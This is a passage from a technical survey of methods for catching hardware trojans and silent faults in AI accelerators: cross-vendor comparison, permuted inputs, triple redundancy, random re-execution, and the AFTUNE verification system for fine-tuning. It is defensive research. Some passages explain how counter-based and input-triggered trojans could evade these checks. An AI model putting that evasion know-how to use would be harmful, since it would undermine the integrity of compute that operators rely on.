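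The test trojan in *FINN-Tro* is triggered by a counter and has a periodic mode and a persistent one. If a periodic payload fires once every million operations, it will rarely fire on the same calculation in two chips with different histories, so comparing their outputs will usually catch it. Running the calculation twice on one chip also helps, because the count advances between runs. But two chips that start together and always do the same work may count in step and fail together. A persistent payload, which stays on after a certain count, is harder to catch. The chips' outputs differ only after one chip reaches that count and before the other does, and from then on both chips may give the same wrong answers permanently. Giving the chips different amounts of work, or occasionally replacing one with a newer chip, would make a mismatch more likely.

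| Fault | Same chip twice | Two chips of the same model | Three chips of the same model with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in one chip | Misses errors that repeat | Detects | Corrects |
| Implant in one shipment | Misses errors that repeat | Detects if the chips come from different shipments | Corrects if only one chip is compromised |
| Data trigger in every chip | Misses | Misses | Misses |
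| Counter in every chip | Detects if only one run fires | Detects if the counts differ enough | Corrects if only one chip fires |

A CPU emulator avoids the common-mode failure in the third row because it reproduces the GPU's rounding without using the GPU's circuits. It could still copy an error that the GPU always makes, since Cankaya filled his table of exponentials by recording the output of real GPUs. A trojan that was dormant during the recording would not affect those values. The main obstacle is that the emulator is slow.

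### Making identical chips see different data

The operator can also give two identical chips different versions of the same problem, so that a trigger may fire on one but not the other. In the example above, the second chip could receive A with its columns swapped and B with its rows swapped. A then has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and B has rows (7, 8) and (5, 6). The product is unchanged, and its bottom-left entry is 4 × 7 + 3 × 5 = 43. This chip never receives a 3 followed by a 4 from the same row, so it returns 43 while the first chip returns 47.

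In floating point, the comparison needs a tolerance again if the change affects rounding.

| Change | Do correct results stay identical? | Trigger that could still fire on both chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows of A or the columns of B, then restore the order of the output | Yes, if the software adds every entry in the same way | A pattern within one row of A |
| Reorder the columns of A and the rows of B to match | No, because the order of addition changes | One particular number |
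| Double A and halve B | Yes, unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format | A pattern in the digits, which stay the same |
| Divide the product into tiles of a different size | Usually not | One particular number |

Some of these changes add no time to inference. The operator can reorder the columns of W₅ and W₆ and the rows of W₇ once, in the stored weights, without changing the layer's output except for rounding. Reordering the activations during a run adds time on a memory-bound chip because the chip has to read and write them again.

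A designer who knows which changes the operator uses can choose a trigger that survives them. For example, a circuit that detects a set of numbers in any order would defeat a permutation, though it would probably need more hardware than one that detects a fixed sequence. Choosing a new random permutation for each run would at least prevent the designer from preparing for a particular one. None of the changes in the table affects the final step, which chooses the next token, so a trojan that acts at that step needs a separate check.

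### Software variants on general-purpose processors

The closest experiment is on ordinary processors. In *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors*, Hasan, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used a compiler to turn one program into several versions that do the same job with different instructions. They chose versions that shared as few pairs of consecutive instructions as possible. The processor runs two versions in turn and compares the results. If the results differ, it runs a third version and takes a vote among the three.

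The first experiment measured how often a trigger fires in more than one version of a program. In a simulated 32-bit processor, 18,742 combinations of four rarely active signals occurred while the first version of a small program ran. Only 2,830 of these recurred in the second version, so changing the program avoided about 85% of the triggers. Triggers that required more signals were generally less likely to recur. The third version, which was more similar to the first, avoided fewer triggers than the second did.

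They then inserted nine trojans, one at a time, into a simulated OpenRISC processor running an encryption program:

| What the trojan did | Number of trojans | Detected | Correct result after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired in the first version only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fired in two versions but corrupted only one result | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted two results in different ways | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted two results in the same way | 1 | 0 | 0 |

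The method detected eight trojans and recovered the correct result for six. It missed one, which altered a value that held the text to be encrypted. The two versions had different instructions but used the same text, so they produced the same wrong output, and the processor never ran the third version. This weakness matters for neural networks because two versions of a GPU program may multiply the same weights and activations.

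The result of eight out of nine doesn't estimate how many real trojans the method would catch, because Hasan and colleagues built each trojan to fire in at least one version and decided in advance which would fire in two. They also excluded trojans in the cache and those that keep corrupting results after they activate. Their processor compares its own results, so a trojan could attack the comparison as well. They suggest varying the comparison code too, which would make this attack harder, but the comparison would still run on the suspect chip.

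Nobody appears to have published a test of varied encodings or software variants against a trojan in a neural network accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues argue that permuting the weights sent to the accelerator would keep their trojan from finding the ones it is meant to replace, but they did not test this. They add that permutation alone would not reveal the trojan. Comparing a permuted run with an ordinary one might reveal it, because only the ordinary run would use the altered weights. The two outputs would differ only on inputs that activate the backdoor, which in their example are pictures of stop signs with a special pattern.

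## Comparing chips from different vendors

A trojan built into every chip of one design may survive such changes to the data, but another company's chip should not contain it. In the 2 × 2 example, the first vendor's chip returns 47 and a second vendor's chip returns 43, so the operator learns that one of them is wrong. Engineers call this approach design diversity, the use of independently designed components that are unlikely to share a flaw. The argument for it has four steps:

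1. The operator runs the same computation on chips from two vendors.
2. If one chip contains a trojan, the other contains either none or an unrelated one.
3. Unrelated trojans rarely fire on the same input, and when they do, they probably produce different wrong results.
4. Correct results from the two chips agree closely enough for a wrong one to stand out.

### Independence and collusion

Step 3 is sound if step 2 is. Suppose each vendor's chip contains a trojan that fires on one input in a million, and the triggers are unrelated. Both would then fire on about one input in a trillion. The hypothetical fleet runs a billion calculation steps a day, so this would happen about once every 2.7 years. To escape detection, the two wrong results would also have to match, which is more likely when there are few possible outputs. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so comparing the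 scores behind the answers is safer.

Step 2 is harder to defend. In *Designing Energy-Efficient MPSoC with Untrustworthy 3PIP Cores*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reason that different vendors tend not to collude, so their processor cores will not contain the same trojan. That is plausible for rival companies, but one attacker could compromise both companies' chips without their cooperation. An intelligence agency could recruit an engineer at each vendor or corrupt a shared supplier. There is no track record from which to estimate how likely this is. *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips*, a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, noted that nobody had yet found malicious circuitry in a commercial or military chip.

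An adversary who reached both vendors would still have to make two different designs return matching results. This is probably easiest when the chips choose the next token, because the model's token numbers are the same on every platform. Two trojans that recognise the same rare sequence of token numbers and output the same token would pass any comparison of the text. Using two vendors makes even this attack harder, because the adversary would have to modify each design separately.

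### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence used programs instead of chips. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program to process radar data and determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

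Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If the others had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some students had made equivalent mistakes. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were hard to handle.

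This result applies most directly to accidental design errors, such as two chip teams both mishandling the same rare combination of very large and very small numbers. Unrelated attackers have no shared difficulty leading them to the same trigger, so their trojans should coincide less often than accidental errors do. Knight and Leveson also counted programs that failed on the same input whether or not their wrong outputs matched, so comparing outputs would have caught some of these failures. The experiment is still a good reason not to estimate the chance of two chips failing together by multiplying their separate failure probabilities.

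### What competing accelerators share

Two brands of accelerator usually have overlapping supply chains. The table shows the main overlaps and whether comparing brands would reveal a trojan added at each stage.

| Stage | What the major brands share | Would comparing two brands reveal a trojan added here? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own design | Little, apart from engineers who change employers | Yes, unless one adversary has reached both vendors |
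| Licensed circuit blocks | Controllers for memory and data links, often from Synopsys or Cadence | Not reliably, if both chips contain the block and send it the same data |
| Design tools | Software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Yes, unless the tool plants matching trojans in both designs |
| Fabrication | TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's Blackwell, AMD's MI350, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips | Yes, unless someone at the factory alters both designs to match |
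| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all high-bandwidth memory | Not reliably, if both brands store the data in the same form |
| Packaging | TSMC, which joins processors and memory for both NVIDIA and AMD | Yes, unless someone adds matching circuits to both packages |

Some chips from different vendors share a memory supplier. In 2025 Micron announced that NVIDIA's GB300 and AMD's MI350 both use its high-bandwidth memory. Design work can also overlap, because Broadcom helps develop Google's TPUs and partners with OpenAI on OpenAI's accelerator. Shared software can cause the same errors on different vendors' chips, though not hardware trojans. NVIDIA's and AMD's compilers both build on the open-source LLVM project, and the PyTorch library runs on both companies' chips.

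An operator can find pairs of chips that share fewer suppliers. The Chinese company SMIC makes many of Huawei's Ascend chips. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip, which keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory, so it needs no high-bandwidth memory. But export rules limit who can buy and use some of these chips, and an operator may have its own reasons to distrust a supplier.

Vendor diversity works best against the adversary that *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates as most dangerous. This white paper from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a severity of 10 to a designer, an integrator (who combines circuit blocks from several sources) and a manufacturer who insert trojans together. The severity falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. A designer knows the circuit well enough to choose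 a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect. The scores only rank the threats, and they concern collusion within one supply chain, not between rival vendors.

The shared factory is therefore a weakness, but it is hard to exploit because someone at TSMC would have to find corresponding circuits in two unrelated layouts and modify both. A compromised design tool might do this more easily because it handles the design earlier. *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis* (Pilato, Basu and colleagues, 2018) warns that such tools can insert trojans at each step of the design cycle.

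### SAFER PATH and triple redundancy

Engineers have built several systems around design diversity, mostly with small processors. *SAFER PATH*, by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, describes one from Australia's defence research organisation. It places a small trusted circuit between untrusted processors and their memory. Three processors run the same program in step, and the circuit allows a memory access only if at least two of them request it. The design assumes that independent companies develop the processors from one specification, using different design tools and factories.

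The prototype had 30 processor cores of the same design, arranged in ten groups of three on one reprogrammable chip. When Beaumont and colleagues made one core in a group misbehave, the program continued correctly. When they altered two cores in the same way, the wrong access went through. The test shows that the voting works, but it provides no evidence that different designs would fail differently.

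Voting did not slow the program down, but it required three times as many processors and more power. A version that also moved the program between groups, to hide an encryption key from any one core, was about 2.3 times slower. The trusted circuit for all 30 cores took 1,096 of the chip's logic elements, compared with 2,516 for a single core, so it would be much easier to make and inspect than a trusted processor. The memory had no protection against trojans.

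*TMR* (Li and Skadron, 2015) tested triple redundancy on several programs, including one that multiplied 100 × 100 matrices of random integers. Three copies of a processor took 2.7 to 2.9 times the area of one, and the maximum clock speed fell from 110 to 100 MHz. In one test, a trojan of about 50 lines of code replaced incoming data with garbage after the word "attack" appeared in network traffic. A majority vote among the three copies masked the error and identified the faulty copy.

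Li and Skadron only imitated diversity, by giving the three copies different cache settings. Even identical copies drifted out of step while handling network traffic and needed extra synchronisation points. Processors with different instruction sets would be even harder to synchronise. GPUs from two vendors could not vote on every memory access as these copies did, so an operator would have to compare results less often, such as after each layer or each reply.

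### Rules for assigning work to vendors

A company that designs its own chip often buys ready-made circuit blocks from others. Rajendran, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *High-level synthesis for security and trust*, proposed rules for deciding which vendor's block performs which operation. Sun and colleagues apply two such rules to whole processor cores:

1. The chip runs every task twice, on cores from different vendors, and compares the outputs.
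2. If one task uses another's output, the two tasks run on the same core or on cores from different vendors.

The first rule exposes a wrong result. The second keeps a trojan in one core from triggering another in a core from the same vendor. This second rule can require more than two vendors. In a transformer, for example, the attention stage uses the layer's input, and the addition that follows uses both that input and the attention output. If one core produces the input, a second computes attention and a third does the addition, all three must come from different vendors.

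In *Shielding Heterogeneous MPSoCs From Untrustworthy 3PIPs Through Security-Driven Task Scheduling*, Liu, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) satisfied their rules with at most four vendors and no extra cores, but the schedules became 81% longer. The increase was less than the 100% one might expect from running every task twice, presumably because some copies ran on cores that would otherwise have been idle.

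The rules have known gaps. *Security-Driven Task Scheduling for Multiprocessor System-on-Chips with Performance Constraints* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports that cores can still communicate secretly under the earlier rules, and adds another rule. *TL-HLS* (Sengupta, Bhadauria and Mohanty, 2017) assumes that the factory and the company's own designers are honest, so its method covers only the purchased blocks. According to *SS3* (Yao, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), buying from many vendors is expensive, and there are often too few vendors to follow the rules.

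An AI operator would need a second fleet of chips to follow the first rule. The second rule is unrealistic because the chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data with others from the same vendor.

### Myst: one honest chip is enough

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a device called Myst from 120 smart-card chips. It creates encryption keys, decrypts messages and signs documents. Each chip in a group holds only a share of the secret key, so the key stays safe as long as one chip in the group is uncompromised, whereas a majority vote needs most of the chips to be.

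If each of k chips is compromised independently with probability p, the chance that at least one is uncompromised is 1 − pᵏ. With p = 1% and three chips, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance that one adversary has compromised a supplier common to all three, the risk rises to about one in a thousand, and adding more chips with the same supplier does not reduce it. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit: if a single company designs all the chips, Myst protects only against attacks during fabrication.

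Decryption and signing took less than 1% longer with a group of chips than with one, while each additional chip added about 90 milliseconds to key generation. These figures measure delay, but the chips work at the same time, so a group of three still requires three times the hardware.

This idea only partly applies to neural networks. One honest chip is enough to reveal a wrong result if the operator investigates every mismatch, but not to supply the right result automatically. Smart card chips are also made by a wider range of companies. Mavroudis and colleagues list several makers that own factories, including NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung and Infineon, whereas TSMC makes most of the leading AI accelerators.

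### Different arithmetic on different brands

Step 4 of the argument is the main difficulty for neural networks. Even the A100 and the H100, both from NVIDIA, return different results. Chips from two vendors can also differ in their number formats. For example, most 8-bit floating-point bit patterns represent a number half as large on AMD's MI300X as on NVIDIA's H100. AMD adopted the common format in the later MI350.

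The 4-bit formats differ more. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that can have a fractional part. AMD's MI350 supports a different format, MXFP4, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor that must be a power of two. The operator can still give both chips the same weights by converting the NVFP4 weights to bfloat16. A 4-bit number has at most two significant binary digits and its scale factor has at most four, so their product needs at most six and fits exactly in bfloat16, which has eight. NVFP4's overall scale for the whole matrix can be applied afterwards. The second chip then runs several times slower than it would with 4-bit numbers.

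The activations are harder to match, because the first chip rounds them to 4 bits during the run. The largest values in this format, before scaling, are 3, 4 and 6. If one chip computes an activation as 4.99 and the other as 5.01, the results round to 4 and 6, so a tiny difference in an early layer can become a large one in the next.

These differences force the operator to use a loose tolerance, and a trojan's changes to the output can stay within it. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, ordinary variation between GPU types was already enough to hide a small change in sampling temperature. A trojan that replaces one token with a close alternative would be harder to detect when comparing chips from different vendors than when comparing identical chips. In training, the differences also build up from step to step, so it makes more sense to repeat single steps from saved weights than to compare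 two complete runs.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 8,192 such products is at most about 134 million. This fits in a 32-bit integer, which holds values up to about 2.1 billion. No rounding or overflow occurs, so every correct chip returns the same sum whatever the order of addition. If the nonlinear steps also follow fixed integer rules, the operator can require exact agreement between chips from different vendors. As with cryptographic proofs, this check covers only the integer version of the model. Emulating the first chip's rounding on the second would also give exact agreement, but the published emulators are very slow.

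### A full second fleet or a small audit fleet

Porting a model to another chip means rewriting or retuning the chip-specific programs, then testing that the outputs are close enough. Large companies already do this. Anthropic, for example, serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a TPU compiler bug that sometimes made the operation that finds the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model settings. Checks on matrix products would not have caught this bug, but a comparison with another platform might have. Judging from this case, software bugs will probably cause many of the mismatches an operator sees.

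For the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 chips, the table compares repeating every request on a second vendor's chips with repeating a random 1% of requests, assuming that both vendors' chips are equally fast.

| | Full second fleet | 1% audit fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chips | 1,000 | 10 |
| Extra chips if the ported software runs at half speed | 2,000 | 20 |
| Chance of checking one particular wrong reply | 100% | 1% |
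| Can the operator hold back every wrong reply the comparison detects? | Yes, by waiting for the second result | No, most replies go out unchecked |
| Porting and testing | Needed, with tuning for speed | Needed, but slow software is acceptable |

Inference audits may need even fewer chips, because a finished reply is often three to five times faster to check than to generate. Two to four chips could therefore do the work of ten. The cost of porting does not fall with the number of chips in the same way, so a second vendor is hard to justify for a small operator. For a large operator that has already ported its model, the audit fleet adds only about 1% to its hardware.

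A few chips from a second vendor could also run Freivalds' check on individual matrix products. They would not have to reproduce the first chip's whole run, so differences from earlier layers would not build up and the tolerance could be much tighter. But the operator would have to move the matrices between the chips, which isn't necessary when auditing complete replies.

### Which chip to believe

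When two chips disagree, the operator should not assume that either is correct. The operator should save both outputs, withhold the reply if it has not yet gone out, and repeat the computation on the same chips and on other chips from each vendor.

| Result of the repeats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original two chips now agree | A passing fault, or a trojan triggered by a counter |
| Other chips of the first brand agree with the second brand | A defect in the original chip, or a trojan in only some chips of its brand |
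| Each brand agrees with itself but not with the other | Different rounding, a software bug, or a trojan in a whole design |

The last case needs an independent calculation. The operator can narrow the disagreement to one operation, as in TAO, and recompute it in high precision on an ordinary processor. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices would take about four seconds at 0.3 trillion operations per second. If both chips' results are within the rounding bound, there may be no fault.

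With a chip from a third vendor, the operator can take a majority vote and continue without this investigation. This matters in an aircraft, which cannot stop to investigate. Mavroudis and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, whose flight computer votes among three processors. An AI operator can usually delay a reply or pause a training run, so a third vendor is less valuable, and the operator must also port the model to its chip. If two of the three vendors share a compromised supplier and their chips return the same wrong answer, they will outvote the correct chip, as happened in the test by Beaumont and colleagues.

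## Re-executing a random sample of the work

The audit fleet in the previous section needs little hardware because it repeats only 1% of requests. Whether that is enough to detect a faulty or compromised chip depends on how many results the chip corrupts.

### The detection probability

Suppose the operator re-executes each job with probability s, and re-execution always exposes a wrong result. A job can be a reply, a layer or a training step. If a trojan corrupts k jobs and the operator selects jobs independently, the chance of missing all of them is

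(1 − s)ᵏ.

At s = 1%, the operator misses a single corrupted job 99% of the time. With 100 corrupted jobs, the chance of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance first drops below 1% at 459 corrupted jobs.

| Share re-executed | Corrupted jobs for 50% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 7 |
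| 95% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For a single event, k is 1 and the detection probability is s. To catch the event with 95% probability, the operator has to re-execute 95% of the work, which takes almost as much computation as running everything twice. An operator who knows which jobs matter most can do better by re-executing all of those and sampling the rest.

Sampling works well for finding defective chips. The defective chip in the hypothetical fleet returns 1,000 wrong results a day. A 1% sample would include about ten of them, and the chance of missing all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. But the other 990 or so wrong results would still go out.

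Random re-execution also works well against a provider who cheats to save money, because the savings are small unless the provider cheats on many jobs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* adds that getting caught once would destroy the customer's trust, which should deter such a provider. But a saboteur who needs only one wrong result might accept a 1% risk of being caught.

### Time bombs and cheat codes

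*Trojan-resilience without cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) discusses two kinds of trojan that can pass any ordinary test before deployment. A time bomb activates after a certain number of operations, and a cheat code activates on a chosen input.

A time-bomb trojan can be a simple circuit. *Bomberman*, a paper on defeating these trojans, describes one made of a counter, a comparator that detects when the count reaches a set value, and a signal that switches on the payload. A 32-bit counter that advances 1,000 times a second takes about 50 days to run through all its values, and each extra bit doubles that time. The payload causes no errors in a test that ends before the count reaches the set value.

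A longer test does not help against a cheat code, because random test inputs are very unlikely to include the trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit pattern, a million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including it.

Re-executing a sample of jobs during use tests the chip continuously, so it soon exposes a time bomb that stays active. With a 1% sample, it takes about 100 corrupted jobs, on average, before the operator re-executes one. A cheat code that corrupts a single important reply still escapes detection 99% of the time, or every time if the chip used for re-execution contains the same cheat code.

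### What testing and comparison can guarantee

Chakraborty and colleagues prove how much protection an operator can get from testing chips and then comparing their outputs. They assume the manufacturer may have replaced the whole design of every chip. The operator can first test each chip on up to T inputs against a trusted reference. A small trusted circuit, called the master circuit, then distributes the inputs, compares the outputs and stops at the first mismatch.

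Their theorem shows that the operator will probably detect the trojans unless the share of outputs they corrupt is at most on the order of 1/T. More precisely, for any probability c there is a constant c′ such that every adversary's chance of corrupting a share c′/T of the outputs undetected is below c.

A single chip cannot provide this guarantee. A time bomb could make it return correct results for the first T inputs and wrong results for almost all later inputs, and the master circuit would have nothing to compare them with.

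With two chips, the operator can test one of them on a random number of inputs between 0 and T − 1, then run both on every input. If both contain a time bomb set to activate after two million operations, the one in the tested chip activates first because that chip has a head start, and the outputs differ. The designer cannot compensate for the head start without knowing the random number.

A cheat code can still defeat this scheme, because both chips receive it at the same moment and can return the same wrong answers from then on.

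The 12-chip version prevents this by changing which chips share an input. In each round, the master circuit sends each of three inputs to four chips, and a random bit determines the grouping. Chip 1 shares its input with chip 2 in some rounds and with chip 3 in others. If a trigger switches chips 1 and 2 into a permanently wrong mode, chip 3 will probably still be working correctly the next time the master circuit compares it with chip 1. The 12 chips can return three usable results per round, so each result takes four runs of the computation.

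No scheme of this type can improve on the order of 1/T, however many chips it uses. An adversary can choose a random set of trigger inputs, covering a share p of all inputs, and build the same set into every chip. The chips then all give the same wrong answers, so only the tests against the trusted reference can detect them. If the operator tests m chips T times each, the chance that no test detects a wrong answer is (1 − p)ᵐᵀ, which is the same formula as for sampling. With 12 chips and a million tests each, triggers that cover one input in 12 million go undetected 37% of the time.

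The constants in the proof are large. For the two-chip scheme, Chakraborty and colleagues give explicit values for trojans whose only memory is a counter. With a million tests, such a trojan has less than a 10% chance of corrupting 7.7% of the outputs undetected, and this holds only after about 660 million inputs. If the operator wants that chance below 1%, a million tests guarantee nothing, and a billion tests limit the corrupted share to 1.4%. The paper does not try to optimise these constants, so the real protection may be better.

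Chakraborty and colleagues also conjecture that two chips are enough if the master circuit compares only a random sample. It would send most inputs to one of the two chips, chosen at random, and a few to both. The share sent to both would be 1/√T, where T is the number of tests, because this balances the two best attacks they know. With a million tests, one input in 1,000 would go to both chips, adding only 0.1% to the computation.

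One of these attacks uses a time bomb and succeeds only if the random number of tests is close to its maximum. The other uses a cheat code and succeeds only if both chips receive their first trigger between two successive comparisons. Each attack's chance of success is on the order of 1 in 1,000. Nobody seems to have proved that no better attack exists.

### Applying the theorem to inference and training

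The theorem requires independent inputs drawn from the same distribution and a computation with no evolving state, so that earlier inputs do not affect later outputs. Gałązka (2024), who co-wrote the paper, writes in her thesis *Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans* that the adversary must not influence the inputs a chip receives in use.

Inference can meet the second requirement if each job is a whole request, because the weights stay fixed and the chip can discard the stored K and V rows when the request ends. But it does not meet the first, because anyone who can use the model may be able to send the input that triggers a trojan. A trojan that fires on one random input in a trillion would easily satisfy a limit of 1/T, yet a user who knows the trigger could activate it with every request. Even honest requests are not independent, since many start with the same instructions.

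Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to meet a weaker condition, that no recognisable set of inputs is both rare overall and concentrated in bursts. An attacker can easily create such a burst.

The operator could instead hide the inputs from the chips. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that splits each input into random-looking shares, so that no chip receives the trigger. The scheme places no restriction on the inputs, but it has to stop after about T/2 results.

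A matrix product XW in integers modulo a prime is simple to split between two chips. A trusted machine draws a random matrix R, one chip computes RW, the other computes (X − R)W, and the trusted machine adds the results to get XW. Each chip receives uniformly random numbers instead of the user's data, X. This doubles the matrix arithmetic and does not work for the nonlinear steps.

Training meets neither requirement. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the state changes by design. The operator could treat the weights as part of the input, but successive inputs would then be almost identical.

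Suppose a trojan corrupts the weight update at step 40,000 of a 100,000-step run, and the operator re-executes 1% of the steps from saved weights. The sample has a 99% chance of missing step 40,000. Every later step starts from weights affected by the corruption and updates them correctly, so re-executing those steps won't detect the error, even though it may affect the rest of the run.

Later training may correct a random error of this kind. A carefully chosen change to the weights could last longer, but it would probably be hard to make with a hardware trojan.

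### Rules for a sound sample

The sampling formula assumes that the adversary cannot tell which jobs the operator will check. In practice, this takes four rules:

1. The provider commits to every result before the operator chooses any. It can do this by sending a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint for which nobody can feasibly find other matching data.
2. The operator chooses the sample afterwards, using new random numbers. If the operator re-executed every hundredth job, a trojan with a counter could corrupt only the other 99.
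3. The operator hides the choice until the results are fixed. Selected jobs must not differ from the others in timing, batch size or software settings.
4. The operator re-executes the jobs on hardware that does not share the trojan.

If the fourth rule holds only some of the time, the effective sample shrinks. When a share q of the checking chips contains the same trojan, it falls from s to s(1 − q). With 20% of those chips compromised, a 1% sample is only as effective as a 0.8% sample, and with all of them compromised, the effective sample is zero.

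Tests by Hasan and colleagues showed that changing only the software is a weak substitute for using different hardware. Re-executing only a small sample makes it more practical to use a second vendor's chip or a slow trusted processor. If the checking hardware can reproduce the original rounding, the operator can also compare the results bit for bit.

### AFTUNE: recomputing blocks of a training run

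*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies these rules in a system called AFTUNE. It is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the customer's data. The customer never receives the weights, so the checks run in an enclave on the provider's premises:

1. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each of which covers a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps.
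2. During training, the provider saves the activations and gradients that pass between blocks of layers. It also saves the weights and the optimiser's running averages at intervals, and sends hashes of the data at the block boundaries to the customer.
3. After training, the customer chooses blocks at random.
4. The enclave loads the saved data for each chosen block and checks it against the hashes. It then recomputes the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, and compares the results within a tolerance.

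Each block's output is the next block's input, so the hashes link the whole run. The chain starts from the customer's data and from a hash of the original model that the provider published before the contract.

AFTUNE is designed to catch a dishonest provider, but its enclave runs on an Intel processor, so it can also expose a trojan in the GPUs.

The table gives the costs of fine-tuning on 2,048 samples with a simple optimiser.

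| Model | Block size | Training overhead | Data stored | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
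| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

Hashing usually accounts for most of the training overhead, because training stops until the hashing finishes. With AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, the overhead for Llama with 4 × 8 blocks rises from 21% to 33%.

These overheads do not include the checks themselves. The Llama run has 32 layers and 128 steps, which makes about 128 blocks of size 4 × 8. Checking all of them would take about 1.7 hours of enclave time, while the training took 63 seconds without AFTUNE. Even a 1% sample takes about as long in the enclave as the whole run takes on the GPU. The checks do not occupy the GPUs, and the provider can spread them over several enclaves.

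Storage may be a bigger obstacle for long runs. At the same rate, a million samples would produce about 71 TB of data.

Inference is simpler because it has no backward pass or weight update. For the two language models, AFTUNE added 4–15% to the response time and stored about 1–4 MB per request. Each check took 6–27 seconds.

The paper also calculates the chance of detecting several kinds of cheating in the Llama run with 4 × 8 blocks:

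| What the provider does | Sample | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Replaces every layer of the model at one step | 20% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Changes 20% of the weights at one step | 30% of all blocks | 51.4% |
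| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

In the last row, the whole change fits in one block, so the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked. The same would be true for a hardware trojan that corrupts one update. With smaller blocks, a large change spans more of them, but the training overhead also increases.

The paper notes that if the sample misses a corrupted block, the damage remains in the model and the block's hashes become the starting point for checking its neighbours. Later checks can expose new errors but not the one the sample missed.

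The tolerance for rounding differences is less of a weakness in training checks than in AFTUNE's inference checks, where deliberate changes could pass as bfloat16 rounding errors. In training, the smallest weight changes that altered the model's behaviour as intended were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, even in bfloat16. But the paper measured each change as a single edit. An adversary who spread the edit over thousands of steps might keep each part within the tolerance, because each recomputation starts from weights that already include the earlier parts.

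The customer also has to decide when to check. Checks during training could stop an error from affecting the rest of the run, but the provider can see when the enclaves are busy and learn something about how the customer samples. The paper therefore recommends waiting until training ends. A trojan inside a GPU probably cannot observe the enclaves, so an operator who trusts the software and suspects only the chips can check during training.

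## Monitoring a training run for broken invariants

Re-executing 1% of the steps in a training run will probably miss an error that affects only one step. A check that takes much less computation than re-execution can run at every step. Such checks test invariants, relations that every correct training step satisfies.

### Exact and statistical invariants

Matrix checksums in floating point hold only within a tolerance, but some invariants hold exactly. For example, many training programs save memory by discarding some activations after the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. If the software is deterministic, the two versions must be identical bit for bit.

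Operators also watch the loss, the range of the activations and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradients). These are only statistical invariants, meaning that they usually stay close to their recent values. An unusual batch of data can make the loss jump even when the chip is working correctly, and a faulty chip can return wrong gradients without visibly changing the loss.

| What the operator checks | Type | What an alarm can mean |
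|---|---|---|
| Recomputed activations match the originals | Exact | A hardware error or a software bug |
| Checksums of a matrix product agree | Exact apart from rounding | An error, or a tolerance that is too tight |
| Loss, gradient norm and activations stay near recent values | Statistical | An error, unusual data or unstable training |

### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, showed that the loss can reveal little about such corruption. They used fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests, the same machines on which, as Khosla noted, a checksum test mostly failed. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both with deterministic software, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

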